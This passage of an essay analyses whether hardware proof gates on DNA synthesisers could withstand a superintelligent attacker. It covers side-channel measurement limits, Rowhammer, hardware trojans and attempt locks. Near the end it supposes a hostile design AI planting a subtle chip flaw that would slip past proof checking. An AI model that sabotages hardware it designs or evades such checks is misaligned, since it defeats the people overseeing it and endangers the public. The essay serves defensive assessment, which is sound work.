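If an attack takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting, thinking a thousand times faster shortens it from 100 days to just over 10. Any further speedup in thinking saves almost no time.

The reply in the supplement is that better thinking also reduces the time spent waiting for experiments. An attacker might find the answer in old data, design a faster test, or run many crude tests at once and separate their effects. The main example is general relativity. Scientists waited until 1919 for an eclipse to test Einstein's theory on new data, but known oddities in Mercury's orbit already supported it.

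The computational physicist titotal had answered an earlier version of this argument, in which a superintelligence thinks of general relativity after watching three frames of video of a falling apple. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes them about ten billion times harder, so no analysis of the video could detect the attraction. Henry Cavendish measured such forces with a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance and a cage to keep out the wind. The data on Mercury came from centuries of precise work with telescopes. titotal concludes that some deductions are impossible without the right observations and equipment, however intelligent the observer.

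An attacker may be able to work out from manuals, photographs and published measurements how a chip's software handles a key, or how a type of memory responds to repeated reads, because these are the same in every copy. But the attacker can't deduce from data about other machines which memory cells in one particular synthesiser are weakest, or what its attestation key is, so someone has to get that information out of the machine itself.

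For leaks, mathematicians can calculate how many measurements this takes. de Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues, in *Best Information is Most Successful*, prove a minimum for any given success rate. It holds for every method of analysis, even if the attacker has the best possible knowledge of the device. In simplified form, if each measurement reveals at most I bits about an n-bit key, recovering the whole key reliably takes at least

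n/I

measurements. For a single reading with ordinary random noise, information theory gives

I ≤ ½ log₂(1 + S),

where S is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. If S is 0.01, each reading reveals at most 0.0072 bits, so a 128-bit key takes at least 17,800 readings. If each signature gives the attacker one reading and the chip replaces its key after 1,000 signatures, the readings reveal at most about 7 bits. A superintelligence couldn't extract more from those readings. But it might find a better place for the probe, which raises S, or a second leak that nobody included in the calculation.

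Noise can be impossible to predict. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* considers a ball bouncing between three round disks. If the disks have radius R and are a distance L apart, a tiny error in the ball's position grows by a factor of roughly 1 + 2L/R at each bounce. With L twice R, the factor is 5, so an error the width of an atom grows to more than a centimetre after 12 bounces. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic motion that people have missed, but couldn't recover the information that chaos destroys. A gate can use this unpredictability, for example by letting electrical noise trigger the random refreshes that protect memory from Rowhammer. But an attacker allowed enough attempts can succeed without predicting the noise.

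Energy also limits an attacker. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* observes that any intelligence has to obey conservation of energy and needs equipment to act on the world. Suppose a 1,000-watt transmitter a kilometre away sends radio waves equally in all directions, and the synthesiser's wiring collects them from an area of 100 square centimetres. The wiring then receives less than a millionth of a watt, whatever signal the attacker designs. A metal case would block most of that power, but a directional antenna could deliver far more.

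But energy limits protect less than they seem to, because chips have their own power supply. In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker contributes instructions and the computer supplies all the energy. A limit like the one on Omohundro's spring would therefore have to count any energy inside the machine that an attacker can redirect.

### From the network to the factory

If the attacker can only submit proofs, intelligence helps most with finding a bug in the checker or breaking the signature scheme, neither of which is a physical attack. The attacker could also write proofs that make the checker do unusual work, such as rereading the same lines or switching many circuits at once, to try to disturb the hardware. But if the machine gives only its verdict, always after the same delay, and locks itself after ten rejections, the attacker learns almost nothing about how close an attempt came.

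The attacker might get someone to buy an identical machine and practise on that. A flaw in the design would carry over to the target, but an effect that varies from chip to chip might not. When Thompson moved his circuit, he needed 50 scored tests to find a nearly perfect candidate and about 5,000 more to restore perfect performance. The lock would allow ten tests, without useful scores. A limit on attempts therefore works best against weaknesses that can be exploited only by tuning the attack to the target chip.

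Intelligence can replace the most equipment when the attacker runs code on the same machine as the checker, because the attacker can then use the machine itself to run experiments. A program can measure delays of billionths of a second and try one memory pattern after another without physical access. The Rowhammer attacks on NVIDIA's A6000 improved this way, without new instruments. But a program cannot measure or disturb something that nothing on the machine affects. The safest response is to run only the checker on that machine.

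A physical attack requires manual work, but an AI could provide the expertise for someone with only ordinary soldering skills by choosing where to put the probe and interpreting each measurement. It might also find a cheaper method, as the researchers who attacked server memory did. It can't reduce the number of measurements below the minimum the attack requires, and an enclosure that erases its keys may allow only one attempt per device. The attacker would then have to practise on other copies and succeed on the first attempt at the target device.

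If an attacker can influence a chip's design or manufacture, intelligence helps it most in hiding the change. The attacker doesn't have to find a weakness, because it can add a trojan that responds only to a signal the testers won't try. A superintelligence might design trojans that look like normal variation between chips. But it can't make an untouched chip from another factory repeat the trojan's wrong answer, so comparing answers from chips made in several factories still exposes the error, even if nobody understands the trojan.

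### What AI has done so far

Most of AI's achievements in security have been in software and mathematics. In 2026, AI models found soundness bugs in Lean's kernel and became much better at turning software flaws into working attacks. These tasks suit AI because everything it needs is in files, each attempt takes only computing time, and it can usually tell quickly whether an attempt worked.

AI already helps with parts of a hardware attack. Researchers have used neural networks for about a decade to find traces of secret keys in power measurements, even when random delays shift the signal. Image recognition helps them follow wires through microscope pictures of a chip. Automated testing guided by machine learning has also found bugs in open-source processor designs. In the first two cases, AI speeds up the analysis, but a person still has to prepare the chip and make the measurements.

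The jump in software exploitation therefore doesn't show that physical attacks will become easier at the same rate. AI will probably help attackers first with Verilog designs and firmware, which exist as files. The YubiKey flaw, for example, was in the software of its security chip. An AI with that software could look for operations whose duration depends on a secret before anyone took a physical measurement.

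The record is even weaker evidence about systems far beyond today's. If the strongest current models fail to break a gate, a regulator learns only that it resisted those models for the length of the test. Lean's kernel had also looked safe until better searchers examined it. Human laboratories and current AI can show that a gate is weak, but their failures don't set a limit on what a much better attacker could do. Results like the minimum number of measurements do set a limit for every method of analysis, but they still depend on a measured signal and on nobody finding another leak.

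### Who gets the help first

Proponents of proof gates reply that defenders will have powerful AI too. Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber expect the techniques that are transforming theorem proving and verified software to help with hardware design. But they think replacing today's insecure hardware will be a much larger project than replacing its software.

Defenders have an important advantage before manufacture. They have the complete design, can build test chips with extra sensors, and can let an AI attack those chips millions of times with a graded score for every attempt. When an attack works, they can change the design and start again. Thompson proposed making evolved circuits more reliable by testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that evolution would favour circuits that work on all of them. A defender could use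 the same arrangement to search for disturbances that fool every copy of a checker, although an attacker who had bought ten copies could do the same.

A chip's design is fixed once it is made, but attacks keep improving. Poll's lecture *Attacking smartcards* warns that ten-year-old cards may be easy to break today. In 2024 researchers disclosed Sinkclose, a flaw in AMD processors that dated back to 2006. A synthesiser's chip designed with an AI's help in 2027 may have to resist attacks by an AI built in 2037.

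Suppose breaking a new chip costs $1 million and the cost halves every year (both figures are invented). After ten years, the attack costs about $1,000. If the manufacturer replaces the checking chip every three years, the cost never falls below $125,000, provided each replacement also costs $1 million to break when new. A regulator could enforce this schedule by making the synthesiser's authorisation expire. But a sudden discovery could cut the cost much faster, and the regulator would then need a way to stop every affected machine before replacements were ready.

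The defender's AI may also be hostile. If it writes the chip's design, it has the highest level of access without bribing anyone at a factory. The manufacturer can demand a proof for every change to the Verilog and check the proof with tools the AI didn't write. This would expose a change that breaks the digital specification, but not a layout in which two wires run slightly too close together, so that a particular series of rejected proofs disturbs the output. To find that flaw, people would have to test the finished chip or ask another AI that they had reason to think had different interests.
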